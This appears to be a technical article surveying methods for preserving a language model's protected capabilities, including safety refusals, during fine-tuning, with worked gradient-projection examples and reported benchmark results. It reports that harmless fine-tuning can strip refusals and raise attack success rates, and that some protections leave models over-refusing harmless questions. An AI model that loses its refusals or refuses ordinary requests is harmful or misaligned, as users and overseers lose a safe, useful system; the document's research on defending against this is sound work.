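# Measuring whether protected model capabilities survive fine-tuning

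## What it means for a protected capability to survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network, usually on a fairly small set of examples, to suit it to a new purpose. A company might take a general language model and train it on a few thousand of its own customer conversations. The resulting model is usually better at that job, but it can also get worse in ways nobody intended. It may translate less well, or comply with dangerous requests that it used to decline. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. One family of methods is designed to prevent it by removing the part of each training update that would disturb the ability people want to keep, called the protected capability. People who use these methods then report that the capability survived, but they base this on several kinds of evidence that do not mean the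 same thing.

A network computes its outputs from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts; the models in most of the experiments below have seven or eight billion of them. Training also needs a loss, a single number for how far the outputs are from the wanted ones. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write fine-tuning as a search for the weight change Δθ that minimises

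$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the original weights, s for the standing instructions, u for the user's message and a for the wanted answer. The sum is small when the changed model gives the wanted answers a high probability. Every term concerns the new examples, and none covers translation or refusals, so a weight change can ruin either without raising the sum, as long as the wanted answers remain highly probable.

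### Directions in a space of weights

The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training takes many small steps against the gradient. In a model with billions of weights, the gradient is also a direction in a space with billions of dimensions. The protection methods rely on some basic geometry in that space.

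Two directions are orthogonal when their inner product, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, is zero. A set of directions spans a subspace, which consists of all their weighted sums. The protected directions are those that a method treats as carrying the protected capability, and they span the protected subspace. The method estimates them from reference data, a sample that demonstrates the capability. Projection then subtracts the part of an update that lies in the protected subspace.

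Suppose a model has two weights and the protected direction is (1, 0), the first weight alone. If the training step for a new task is (3, 4), projection removes the 3 and leaves (0, 4). The projected step doesn't affect translation, the protected capability, if translation depends only on the first weight, and it is still four-fifths as long as the original step.

Real networks store their weights in matrices, and two tools for handling matrices come up repeatedly. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix and trains only an addition to it, the product of two thin matrices. The rank of the addition is the number of independent directions it can use. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million. LoRA limits how many directions an update can use, but not which ones, so it does not by itself keep the update away from any particular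 direction. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of pieces, each with one input direction, one output direction and a size, called its singular value. Keeping only the k largest pieces gives the best rank-k approximation of the matrix. This is a standard way to reduce hundreds of reference examples to a few protected directions.

### Two running cases

A hypothetical firm fine-tunes a general model to summarise insurance claims and wants it to keep its ability to translate between English and German. Translation is the protected capability, a few hundred sentence pairs serve as reference data, and other sentence pairs serve as the test. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest measurements to this case, covering almost 30 combinations of model and further training on 12 public benchmarks,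 before and after that training. It found mostly low-to-moderate forgetting, well below what much of the earlier literature would suggest, although models specialised for mathematics lost more.

That result makes it harder to show that a protection method works. If ordinary fine-tuning would have left translation intact, a good translation score after protected fine-tuning is no evidence that the protection worked. Testing the method therefore requires comparing the protected run with an unprotected one.

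The other running case is a model that should keep its refusals after being adapted to a harmless task. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) first trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests and half harmless requests that only look harmful. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 school mathematics problems and measured its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful reply. The rate was 66.0% after plain fine-tuning, 0.9% with A-GEM, a form of gradient projection, and 0.5% with dark experience replay, which rehearses stored safety examples during training and keeps the model's outputs on them close to the original ones. The two methods lowered mathematics accuracy from 24.8% to 22.6% and 22.0%, respectively. When the new task was judging the sentiment of film reviews, plain fine-tuning gave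 an attack success rate of only 6.2%, so a method tested on that task alone would have had little damage to prevent.

Refusal, unlike translation, can be excessive. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0% but is useless. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B on three harmless tasks in a row while rehearsing written-out safe answers. At the end, the attack success rate averaged 1.0%, compared with 52.1% for the original model, but the share of harmless, suspicious-sounding questions that the model refused had risen from 13.0% to 66.4%. The protected capability therefore has to be distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, and a test of it needs both.

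The roles can also be reversed, as when a developer trains a model to be safer. Safety is then the new task, and general ability is what needs protecting. The loss of general ability, usually called the alignment tax, is the score on general tests before safety training minus the score after it. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured it on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Training on safe answers raised one safety score from 44.83 to 90.48 but lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 64.33 to 57.30. With projection, the instruction-following score was 63.03 and the safety score was 87.37. The mathematics is the same as in the refusal case, and only the reference data differ.

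### One failure under two names

Continual learning, the study of models that learn tasks one after another, developed its terms and many of its methods before chatbots existed. Its researchers treat catastrophic forgetting as the central problem and have tried to reduce it by penalising changes to important weights, rehearsing old examples and projecting gradients.

Safety researchers found the same failure when they asked what customers could do to a model once a company let them fine-tune it. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca, a common set of harmless instructions. The share of harmful test requests that received answers rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. They described this as a degradation of safety alignment and offered two possible explanations, catastrophic forgetting and an inherent tension between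 being helpful and being harmless.

Research on continual learning and research on safety alignment were separate for a while. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that continual-learning methods had focused on preserving learned tasks rather than alignment. Alssum and colleagues applied these methods to alignment by treating safety training as the old task and the customer's data as the new one, and their results show that existing remedies for forgetting also work in this setting.

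It is less certain that the cause also carries over. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a later Meta model, on 100 Alpaca examples chosen because their gradients conflicted least with safety. If gradient conflict were the only cause, refusals should have survived, but the attack success rate ended above 52% in all six comparisons. They also found refusals far more brittle than other learned abilities. Fine-tuning on 100 random examples raised attack success from 0% to 59.6% in a version trained on 10,000 refusals, while it lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 77.4% in a version trained on science questions.

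The first finding is weaker than it may seem, because one of the two methods for choosing examples ranked them by their resemblance to a single gradient computed from harmful training data. That ranking can miss examples that disturb refusals in other ways. The second finding suggests caution in applying a result about arithmetic to refusals, even when the same method protects both.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

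Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with a projection method and reports that the protected capability survived. The report may rest on any of these claims:

1. Avoidance: the updates stayed out of the protected directions.
2. Relevance: the capability depends on those directions.
3. Score: performance on a chosen test did not fall.
4. Survival: the capability is still there under other prompts and after further training.

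The two-weight model shows that all four are distinct. Its protected direction was the first weight, and the projected step was (0, 4), so avoidance holds exactly. If translation depends only on the second weight, relevance is false and the protection does not reduce the step's damage. If translation depends on both weights, relevance holds, since changing the first would harm translation, but the score can still fall because the second has changed. And if translating everyday sentences depends on the first weight and translating legal ones depends on the second, a test of everyday sentences shows no loss even though legal translation is ruined.

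The experiments of Sun and colleagues show something close to avoidance without relevance. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of better and worse answers to make it safer, and tracked its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The score started at 3.33% and fell to 1.57% without projection. With two protected directions, re-estimated every five steps, it was 3.35%. When they estimated the directions only once, it was 1.50%, no better than with no protection, although the method kept removing the same component from every gradient. A single protected direction taken from data on helpfulness gave 1.94%. These gaps are all under two points, on a test where the model scored poorly from the start, so they illustrate the problem rather than prove it. A plausible explanation is that the directions that matter change as the weights change. Sun and colleagues describe their guarantee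 as local, holding for small steps and for the particular reference losses they chose.

A protected capability's score can collapse even when its relevance is preserved. Guo and colleagues decoded the intermediate layers of their refusal-trained Llama model after fine-tuning it on the hundred harmless examples, to see which words each layer made more likely. The signal for refusal words still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance words grew earlier and became stronger, so the model complied. They used no projection in that run, so it shows only that a method could preserve everything that promotes refusal and still lose the refusals because something else outweighs it.

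Survival is always relative to the original model, so a model can also keep its refusal direction and still refuse poorly if it refused poorly before fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked this direction, which is the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and on harmless prompts. Their original Mistral model had an attack success rate of 52.1%, meaning it complied with that share of harmful requests. In one set of runs, the direction stayed almost parallel to the original, with a cosine of 0.976 (1 means parallel), and the attack success rate was 46.7%, close to the original rate. In another set, the direction turned much further, to a cosine of 0.718, and the rate was 1.0%.

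Ordinary testing gives the least support for the step from a score to a claim of survival, because no test set contains every prompt and no experiment includes every later round of training. A developer can at most claim that, on specified tests and after a specified amount of further training, the loss was no larger than a limit fixed in advance. Results from Guo and colleagues show why the amount of training matters. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate fell from 6.2% to 2.4%. Anyone who stopped there would have concluded that the model's refusals were intact. With 5,000 examples of the same harmless data, the rate was 44.8%, while the score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 68.2% to 65.3%.

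A test can also err in the other direction, recording a loss when the knowledge is still in the weights. Continual-learning researchers call this spurious forgetting. For example, Harmon and colleagues describe how a model specialised for coding may answer a question about a US president and then continue into program code, which makes the answer hard to extract.

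## Projecting gradients away from protected tasks

Gradient projection is meant to guarantee that updates stay out of the protected directions. The method computes the gradient of the loss on reference data and subtracts its overlap with the new task's gradient from the latter before changing any weights. Continual-learning researchers developed it on small image classifiers, and more recent versions work on language models with billions of weights.

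### The first-order guarantee

Let p be the protected gradient, meaning the gradient of the loss L on the reference data, and let g be the gradient of the new task. An ordinary training step changes the weights by Δθ = −ηg, where η is the step size, or learning rate. A Taylor expansion estimates the protected loss after the step from its derivatives before the step:

$$L(\theta+\Delta\theta) = L(\theta) + p^\top \Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta + \dots$$

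H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how p changes as the weights move. For an ordinary step, the first-order term is −η pᵀg. The step therefore lowers both the protected loss and the new one when p and g have a positive inner product, but raises the protected loss when the inner product is negative and the two tasks conflict.

Projection replaces g with

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{p^\top g}{p^\top p}\,p$$

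This vector is orthogonal to p, so the first-order term is zero. To first order, the step still lowers the new task's loss by η times the squared length of g̃. Sun and colleagues prove that no other direction orthogonal to the protected gradients lowers it faster. The guarantee of no first-order change does not cover the curvature term, ½η² g̃ᵀHg̃, or the smaller terms after it. It also applies only to the loss on the reference data, which is a stand-in for the capability.

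Take p = (3, 4) and g = (2, −4), and let H be the diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1, so that the protected loss curves ten times as sharply along the first weight as along the second. The inner product is −10, so the tasks conflict. Projection adds 0.4p to g and gives (3.2, −2.4). The protected loss rises by 10η + 28η² without projection and by 54.08η² with it:

| Step size | Rise without projection | Rise with projection |
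|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.103 | 0.005 |

Projection removed the term in η but nearly doubled the term in η², because it turned the step towards the first weight, along which the loss curves sharply. At step sizes above about 0.38, the projected step would do more damage than the ordinary one.

Small steps help only if p is recomputed between them. Ten steps of size 0.01 along the same direction, (3.2, −2.4), end at the same point as one step of size 0.1, so the protected loss still rises by 0.54. Recomputing p before each of the ten steps, with g held fixed, limits the total rise to about 0.045.

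### Blocking only the harmful steps

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, applied this reasoning to classifiers that learn 20 image tasks in a row. Their method, GEM, stores a small memory of examples from each earlier task. At every step it computes one gradient g_k per earlier task and checks its inner product with the new gradient. If none is negative, GEM uses the new gradient unchanged. Otherwise it looks for the closest vector that satisfies every constraint:

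$$\min_{\tilde g}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g-\tilde g\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde g^\top g_k \ge 0 \ \text{ for every earlier task } k$$

The solution adds a non-negative multiple of each g_k to g, so finding it means solving for one unknown per earlier task instead of one per weight. With a single earlier task, the solution reduces to the formula for g̃ above, which is used only when the inner product is negative. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato assume that the loss is nearly linear over a small step and that the stored examples represent the old tasks.

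GEM allows steps that lower an old task's loss, so learning a new task can improve an old one. This happened in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiment on rotated handwritten digits. After one pass through each task's data, GEM's accuracy on earlier tasks had risen by an average of 5 percentage points since the network learned them, while an unprotected network's had fallen by 8. After five passes, GEM's accuracy had fallen by 2 points and the unprotected network's by 40. Some of GEM's gain after one pass may be due to a small constant that the researchers added to the multiples, which pushes updates towards improving old tasks.

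GEM is slow because it computes a new gradient for every earlier task at every step. Training on the rotated digits took 135 seconds, compared with 11 for the unprotected network. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) replaced the separate constraints with one. A-GEM draws a random batch from the whole memory, computes its average gradient and projects the new gradient only if it conflicts with that average.

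A-GEM's average gradient can hide a conflict with one of the protected tasks. Suppose two protected tasks have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new gradient is (−1, 3). A descent step using the new gradient would raise the first task's loss and lower the second's. GEM would change the gradient to (0, 3). A-GEM would leave it unchanged, because its inner product with the average, (0.5, 0.5), is positive. Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge that GEM gives better guarantees for the worst-affected task, while A-GEM gives better ones for average accuracy.

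This matters for refusals, which Alssum and colleagues protected with A-GEM. If the memory mixes harmful and harmless requests, a step can make the model refuse more harmless requests and still satisfy A-GEM's constraint, as long as it improves the handling of harmful ones by more. Using a separate constraint for each kind of request would block that step, at least to first order.

### Protecting outputs instead of losses

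Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, changed what the method protects. A classifier produces one number, a logit, for each possible label, and the largest logit determines its answer. Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) protects the gradients of these outputs with respect to the weights. The two kinds of gradient are related by the chain rule:

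$$\nabla L = \nabla f \cdot (a - y)$$

Here f stands for the logits, a for the probabilities the model assigns to the labels, and y for the correct answer, coded as 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. On an example the model has learned well, a − y is close to zero, and so is the loss gradient. A small gradient can still have a useful direction, but in a batch average, the few examples the model gets wrong will outweigh the many it gets right. The output gradient ∇f doesn't shrink this way.

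OGD works as follows:

1. When training on a task ends, compute the gradient of the correct label's logit for a sample of its examples. Farajtabar and colleagues used 200 gradients in their experiments on handwritten digits.
2. Make these gradients orthogonal to one another and to those already stored, by subtracting overlaps one at a time (the Gram–Schmidt procedure).
3. During later tasks, subtract from every new gradient its components along all the stored directions.

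In a test with five tasks, each scrambling the pixels of the digits differently, the network trained with OGD ended with 79.5% accuracy on the first task, compared with 60.6% after unprotected training. Large learning rates made OGD worse, as expected from the curvature term. OGD stores no user data, which may help with privacy, but each gradient it stores has as many entries as the network has weights. For a model with seven billion weights, 200 gradients would contain 1.4 trillion numbers.

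OGD projects whether or not the tasks conflict, because it aims to keep old outputs from changing in either direction. This also prevents a new task from improving an old one, which is why Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had decided against freezing old predictions. Methods that always project away from a loss gradient have the same drawback, and they lose more progress the more the two tasks have in common. If the new gradient in the two-dimensional example is instead (2, 4), its inner product with p is 22, and an ordinary step of size 0.01 lowers the protected loss by about 0.217. GEM would leave this gradient unchanged, whereas a method that always projects would reduce it to (−0.64, 0.48). That removes the improvement to the protected task and almost 97% of the first-order progress on the new one.

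### What the proof for OGD assumes

Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, prove that OGD forgets nothing under certain conditions. They work in the neural tangent kernel regime, a theory of extremely wide networks whose outputs respond almost linearly to changes in the weights:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$$

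In this regime ∇f stays constant throughout training. If the memory holds the gradient for an example x and every later update is orthogonal to that gradient, those updates never change the last term, so the output for x stays exactly the same however many tasks follow. The first-order guarantee is exact here because the output is assumed to be linear in the parameters and so has no curvature.

The no-forgetting theorem covers only training examples whose gradients are in memory. A separate theorem bounds the expected loss on unseen examples, but it does not guarantee that the model's answers to them stay the same. The version of OGD that both papers mainly use stores only the correct label's gradient, so in a classifier with several labels, another label's logit can still rise above the correct one's.

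The same researchers tested how far practice departs from the theory on sequences of 10 to 20 image tasks, where OGD lost between 9.7 and 20.9 points of accuracy per earlier task. They then recomputed the stored gradients after each task to account for changes in ∇f. On rotated digits, where the network had only about two weights per training example, this reduced the drop in accuracy from 17.8 to 8.6 points. On a bird-recognition benchmark with more than 1,100 weights per example, it made almost no difference (13.0 and 12.9 points). Outdated gradients therefore explain much of the forgetting in the small network but hardly any in the larger one, where the limited set of examples in memory is a likely cause.

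### OGPSA: a small basis, refreshed during training

Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA) is the method with which Sun and colleagues protected general ability during safety training. It uses loss gradients, as GEM does, but always projects, as OGD does. It avoids OGD's storage problem by keeping very few directions and replacing them often:

1. Every K steps, compute one gradient on a small batch from each reference set.
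2. Apply Gram–Schmidt to these gradients, discarding any that nearly duplicate another. The results form the columns of a matrix U.
3. At each step, compute the safety gradient g and replace it with

$$\tilde g = g - UU^\top g$$

4. Update the weights with g̃, and keep U until the next refresh.

The main experiments used two reference sets of 200 examples each, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, so U had at most two columns in a space of seven or eight billion dimensions. The safety data had 10,000 examples. Training ran first on written refusals, with K = 30, and then on pairs of better and worse answers, with K = 5. The projection is exact for the U in use, but U comes from small batches and can be up to 29 steps old.

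Sun and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct before safety training, after both stages without projection, and after both stages with it. Higher scores are better:

| Test | Qwen: before | Without | With | Llama: before | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 | 67.28 | 43.25 | 57.67 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.03 | 1.90 | 0.28 | 3.28 |
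| AdvGLUE (deliberately altered text) | 77.55 | 66.92 | 72.35 | 46.30 | 34.51 | 43.73 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 | 71.07 | 69.00 | 70.00 |
| StrongReject (resisting harmful requests) | 44.83 | 95.53 | 97.14 | 56.59 | 99.87 | 94.48 |
| WildChat (refusing toxic requests) | 16.00 | 65.80 | 63.60 | 15.80 | 59.40 | 45.80 |

On Qwen, safety training lowered the IFEval score by 12.4 points, and projection recovered 97% of that loss. It recovered 89% of the loss on SimpleQA and 51% on AdvGLUE, but on MMLU it increased the loss from 1.4 points to 2.9. On Llama, projection recovered 60% of the IFEval loss, but the model also refused fewer toxic requests than after training without projection. Part of the retained ability may therefore reflect weaker safety training.

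Sun and colleagues also report an average gain over the original model. On Qwen, projection raises this gain from 33.98% to 42.74%. It is the mean of the percentage changes on ten tests, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate it. A 2.5-point rise in the SimpleQA score accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement. They advise relying on the individual scores, and the IFEval result is much stronger evidence than the average.

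A simpler remedy is to mix general examples into the safety data. With 10,000 such examples, Qwen scored 3.49 on SimpleQA but only 56.93 on IFEval. Its StrongReject score was 73.16, far below the 97.14 with projection. Projection was also faster than mixing. The first stage of training took 1 hour 49 minutes without protection, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and 4 hours 5 minutes with mixed data. Gradient Projection Memory, which protects the inputs to each layer, retained less than OGPSA on both SimpleQA and IFEval in the same setting.

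It is less clear that OGPSA protects the abilities its reference data demonstrate. Sun and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 school mathematics problems and repeated the first stage on Qwen. The SimpleQA score was 3.44, close to the 3.61 with the usual data and far above the 0.79 without projection. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the gradients share some component that has little to do with truthfulness, such as the form of an ordinary helpful answer. In the translation case, a developer who got a good result with translation examples could not assume that it depended on their being about translation.

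### Projecting only when gradients conflict

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, return to GEM's sign test for the opposite problem, keeping refusals intact while a customer fine-tunes the model. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), rests on three measurements:

- Safety gradients were compact. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ten largest singular directions held 85% of the safety gradient's squared size, compared with 45% for mathematics and 35% for code.
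- They often conflicted with the gradients of harmless tasks, although the inner product changed sign during training.
- A single safety example gave nearly the same main directions as a full batch, with an overlap above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement.

At each step, SPF computes the customer's gradient on a batch of 64 examples and the safety gradient on one example, a request to bypass safety checks followed by a short refusal. If their inner product is zero or positive, SPF leaves the customer's gradient unchanged. If it is negative, SPF arranges both gradients as matrices matching the model's weight matrices. It then takes the k largest output directions of each safety matrix as the columns of U and subtracts UUᵀG from the customer's gradient matrix G. With k = 10 and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, one safety example blocks 40,960 of almost 16.8 million dimensions, far more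 than the two directions OGPSA blocks.

The experiments covered three models and three kinds of customer data: 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, school mathematics problems, and database queries. These are the attack success rates after five passes through the data, in percent:

| Model | Customer data | Before | Plain fine-tuning | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful | 1.5 | 95.5 | 1.9 |
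| | Mathematics | 1.5 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| | Code | 1.5 | 28.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Harmful | 23.6 | 98.5 | 24.0 |
| | Mathematics | 23.6 | 29.4 | 1.8 |
| | Code | 23.6 | 34.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful | 12.1 | 98.8 | 12.4 |
| | Mathematics | 12.1 | 14.5 | 0.3 |
| | Code | 12.1 | 21.8 | 1.5 |

Elsewhere in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues give the rate for Qwen after plain fine-tuning on code as 27.0%, which does not change the pattern. SPF reduced the customer's gains from fine-tuning very little. Llama's mathematics accuracy rose from 76.7% to 84.9% with plain fine-tuning and to 84.7% with SPF. Larger values of k, such as 100 or 1,000, lowered mathematics accuracy noticeably.

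When models were fine-tuned on harmful data, SPF returned each one almost exactly to its starting point, so Mistral still complied with about a quarter of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on harmless data, all three models refused more harmful requests than before. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the steps that SPF lets through because they also lower the safety loss. An unconditional projection would discard this helpful transfer.

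Their theory extends the first-order argument by bounding the part it ignores. If the curvature of the safety loss is at most C, each projected step raises that loss by no more than

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,C\,\eta^2\,\lVert\tilde g\rVert^2$$

In the two-dimensional example, C is 10 and the squared length of g̃ is 16, so the bound at a step size of 0.1 is 0.8. The actual rise is 0.54. The bound requires the first-order term to be zero, but keeping only the k largest directions leaves some of the safety gradient unprotected. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, which rescales updates after projection and can turn them back towards the protected directions.

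The choice of safety example also matters. When Zhang and colleagues used an example from one category of harm, such as illegal activity, the protection did not always carry over to other categories. A generic refusal worked about as well as a batch of 64 varied examples. But a generic refusal doesn't show which requests the model should answer, and SPF accepts any step that makes that refusal more likely. Some of the very low attack rates could therefore come from a model that refuses too readily, as happened with the rehearsed safe answers of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. The main results include mathematics, code and knowledge scores, which rule out a general collapse, but no refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous.

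## Protecting layer inputs and weight directions

OGPSA and SPF take their protected directions from loss gradients, so their guarantee holds only to first order. Other methods work on one weight matrix at a time, and most of them protect the inputs that the matrix receives while the model uses the protected capability. If a weight change multiplied by an input gives zero, the layer's output for that input stays the same, however large the change is.

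### Why a layer's gradient depends on its inputs

Most of a language model's weights belong to linear layers. A linear layer multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W to produce an output z = Wx. The inputs are activations, the internal values that the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word). Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the weights:

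$$\nabla_W L = \delta x^\top$$

The entry in row i and column j of one token's gradient matrix is δᵢxⱼ, so every row is a multiple of the input x. The gradient for a batch is the sum of these matrices over its tokens, so each of its rows is a weighted sum of the batch's inputs. Plain gradient descent therefore changes the rows of W only within the span of the layer's training inputs.

One training step on an input x changes the layer's output for another input x′ by −ηδ(xᵀx′). If the two inputs are orthogonal, the output for x′ stays the same. Two tasks interfere within a layer only to the extent that their inputs overlap.

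Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. Let the protected input be (1, 0), the new task's input (0.6, 0.8), and δ = (1, −2). The gradient is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -1.2 & -1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Projecting each row away from (1, 0) sets the first column to zero. The step then doesn't change the output for the protected input. For the new input, it has 64% of the effect it would have had without projection, because 0.8² = 0.64 of that input's squared length lies outside the protected direction.

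### Gradient Projection Memory

Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, turned this into a method for image classifiers that learn several tasks in a row. Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) works as follows:

1. Train on the first task without any constraint.
2. Run a random sample of its examples through the network and collect each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix R.
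3. Apply singular value decomposition to R and keep the fewest directions that hold a chosen share ε of its energy, the sum of its squared singular values. These directions form the columns of Q.
4. On the next task, replace each gradient matrix G with G − GQQᵀ.
5. When that task ends, remove the stored directions from its activations, decompose what remains, and add new directions to Q until the share ε is reached again.

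If R has singular values of 6, 2 and 1, their squares are 36, 4 and 1. The first direction holds 88% of the energy and the first two hold 98%, so a threshold of 95% keeps two directions.

GPM avoids OGD's storage problem because an input direction for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has only 4,096 entries. Saha and colleagues compared the two methods on ten tasks, each with digit images scrambled in a different way. GPM used about 1/400 as much memory as OGD and trained in 245 seconds instead of 1,658. After the final task, GPM's average accuracy was 93.9%, compared with 82.6% for OGD and 96.7% for a network that learned all ten tasks together.

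### When outputs stay exactly the same

Suppose that ΔWx = 0 for every protected input x in every linear layer, and that training changes no other parameters. The first layer then receives the same inputs as before and produces the same outputs. The operations between linear layers, such as attention and normalisation, depend only on those outputs and on frozen parameters, so the second layer's inputs are also unchanged. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the model's final outputs on the protected examples are exactly unchanged. This result holds for any step size and does not rely on a Taylor expansion.

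For a model that writes text, the protected inputs have to include activations from its replies. If they cover only the prompts, the probabilities for the first token of each reply stay the same, but every later token depends on activations that the condition doesn't cover.

In practice, at least three things break the guarantee.

**The basis is incomplete.** A few hundred sentences can contain more tokens than a layer has input dimensions. Their activations then usually span the whole space, and only ΔW = 0 would preserve all of them. GPM keeps the largest directions instead, which leaves

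$$\Delta W x = \Delta W\,(x - QQ^\top x)$$

A threshold of 95% leaves 5% of the activations' total squared length unprotected. If an input has 5% of its squared length outside the protected subspace, the unprotected part is 22% as long as the input. Some inputs will have a larger unprotected part, because the threshold applies to the sample as a whole. Any change in one layer's output alters the next layer's input, which may then move further outside the protected subspace. On old image tasks, Saha and colleagues found that raising the threshold brought ΔWx closer to zero and reduced forgetting.

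**New inputs fall outside the span.** The insurance firm might collect activations from everyday German sentences and later need the model to translate contracts. The argument covers a contract only if, at every layer, the contract's activations lie in the span of the activations from the everyday sentences.

**Other parameters change.** Many linear layers add a bias b, so that z = Wx + b. The gradient of the loss with respect to b is δ, with no factor of x. A step on b shifts z by the same amount for every input, protected or not, and projecting the gradient of W doesn't prevent this. Saha and colleagues used networks without biases and froze the normalisation parameters after the first task. In most of their experiments, each task also had its own output layer. Anyone applying GPM to a language model has to make similar arrangements or give up exact preservation.

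### Choosing which directions to protect

Recent methods for language models differ in where they get the protected directions. *OPLoRA* (Xiong and Xie, 2026) takes them from the weights alone, while *Fora* (Zhou and Xie, 2026) uses the main directions of the capability's activations. Two other methods allow updates only in a null space, the set of directions in which the reference activations have no component. GuardSpace, from *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), computes the null space from harmful prompts to keep a model's refusals intact. NSPO, from *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), computes it from general tasks to keep general ability intact during safety training.

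| Method | Update rule | What it protects | Reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | G → G(I − QQᵀ) | Main activation directions of earlier tasks | Inputs from each earlier task |
| OPLoRA | ΔW = (I − UₖUₖᵀ) BA (I − VₖVₖᵀ) | The k largest singular directions of W | None |
| Fora | ΔW = (I − UₖUₖᵀ) T (I − QQᵀ) + rescaling term | The capability's 16 main activation directions, and the 100 largest output directions of W | 500 to 1,000 inputs without labels |
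| GuardSpace | ΔW = (B\*A\* − BA) P | All activation directions of harmful prompts | 520 harmful prompts for the starting point and 520 for P |
| NSPO | G → GP | All activation directions of general tasks | Inputs from general tasks |

Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and P projects onto the null space. Uₖ and Vₖ hold the output and input directions of the k largest singular values of W. BA is a low-rank product of the kind LoRA trains, and T is a full trainable matrix. GuardSpace starts from BA and ends at B\*A\*.

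GPM and NSPO project each gradient, so the optimiser can still alter the update afterwards. The other three build the projection into the formula for the weights, so the constraint holds however the optimiser changes A, B or T.

### Large weight directions

W maps each input singular direction vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is the matching output direction and σᵢ is the singular value. OPLoRA uses two projections to make ΔWvᵢ = 0 and uᵢᵀΔW = 0 for the k pairs with the largest singular values, so W + ΔW still maps each protected vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ. Xiong and Xie prove this for any A and B, and they show that a projection on the output side alone would not be enough.

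OPLoRA's proof is about the weight matrix, but a real sentence's activations usually have components outside the k protected input directions, and ΔW can change the output through those components. OPLoRA must therefore also assume that essential knowledge is concentrated where the weights are largest. Its advantage is that it needs no reference data.

The evidence for that assumption is weak. Xiong and Xie trained Llama-2-7B on commonsense questions and then tested it on mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. Plain LoRA scored 29.08, 20.2 and 43.06, and OPLoRA with k = 128 scored 29.88, 20.4 and 43.63. With k = 16, OPLoRA's reported scores are identical to plain LoRA's on all three tests. OPLoRA's gain was larger after training on mathematics, when it scored 67.26 on a set of easy science questions and plain LoRA scored 62.24. However, MiLoRA, which starts from the smallest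 singular directions but doesn't constrain later updates, scored 67.12. The comparison also has no scores for the original model, so it can be used to rank the methods but not to measure how much the model forgot under each one.

### Fora's test of activation directions

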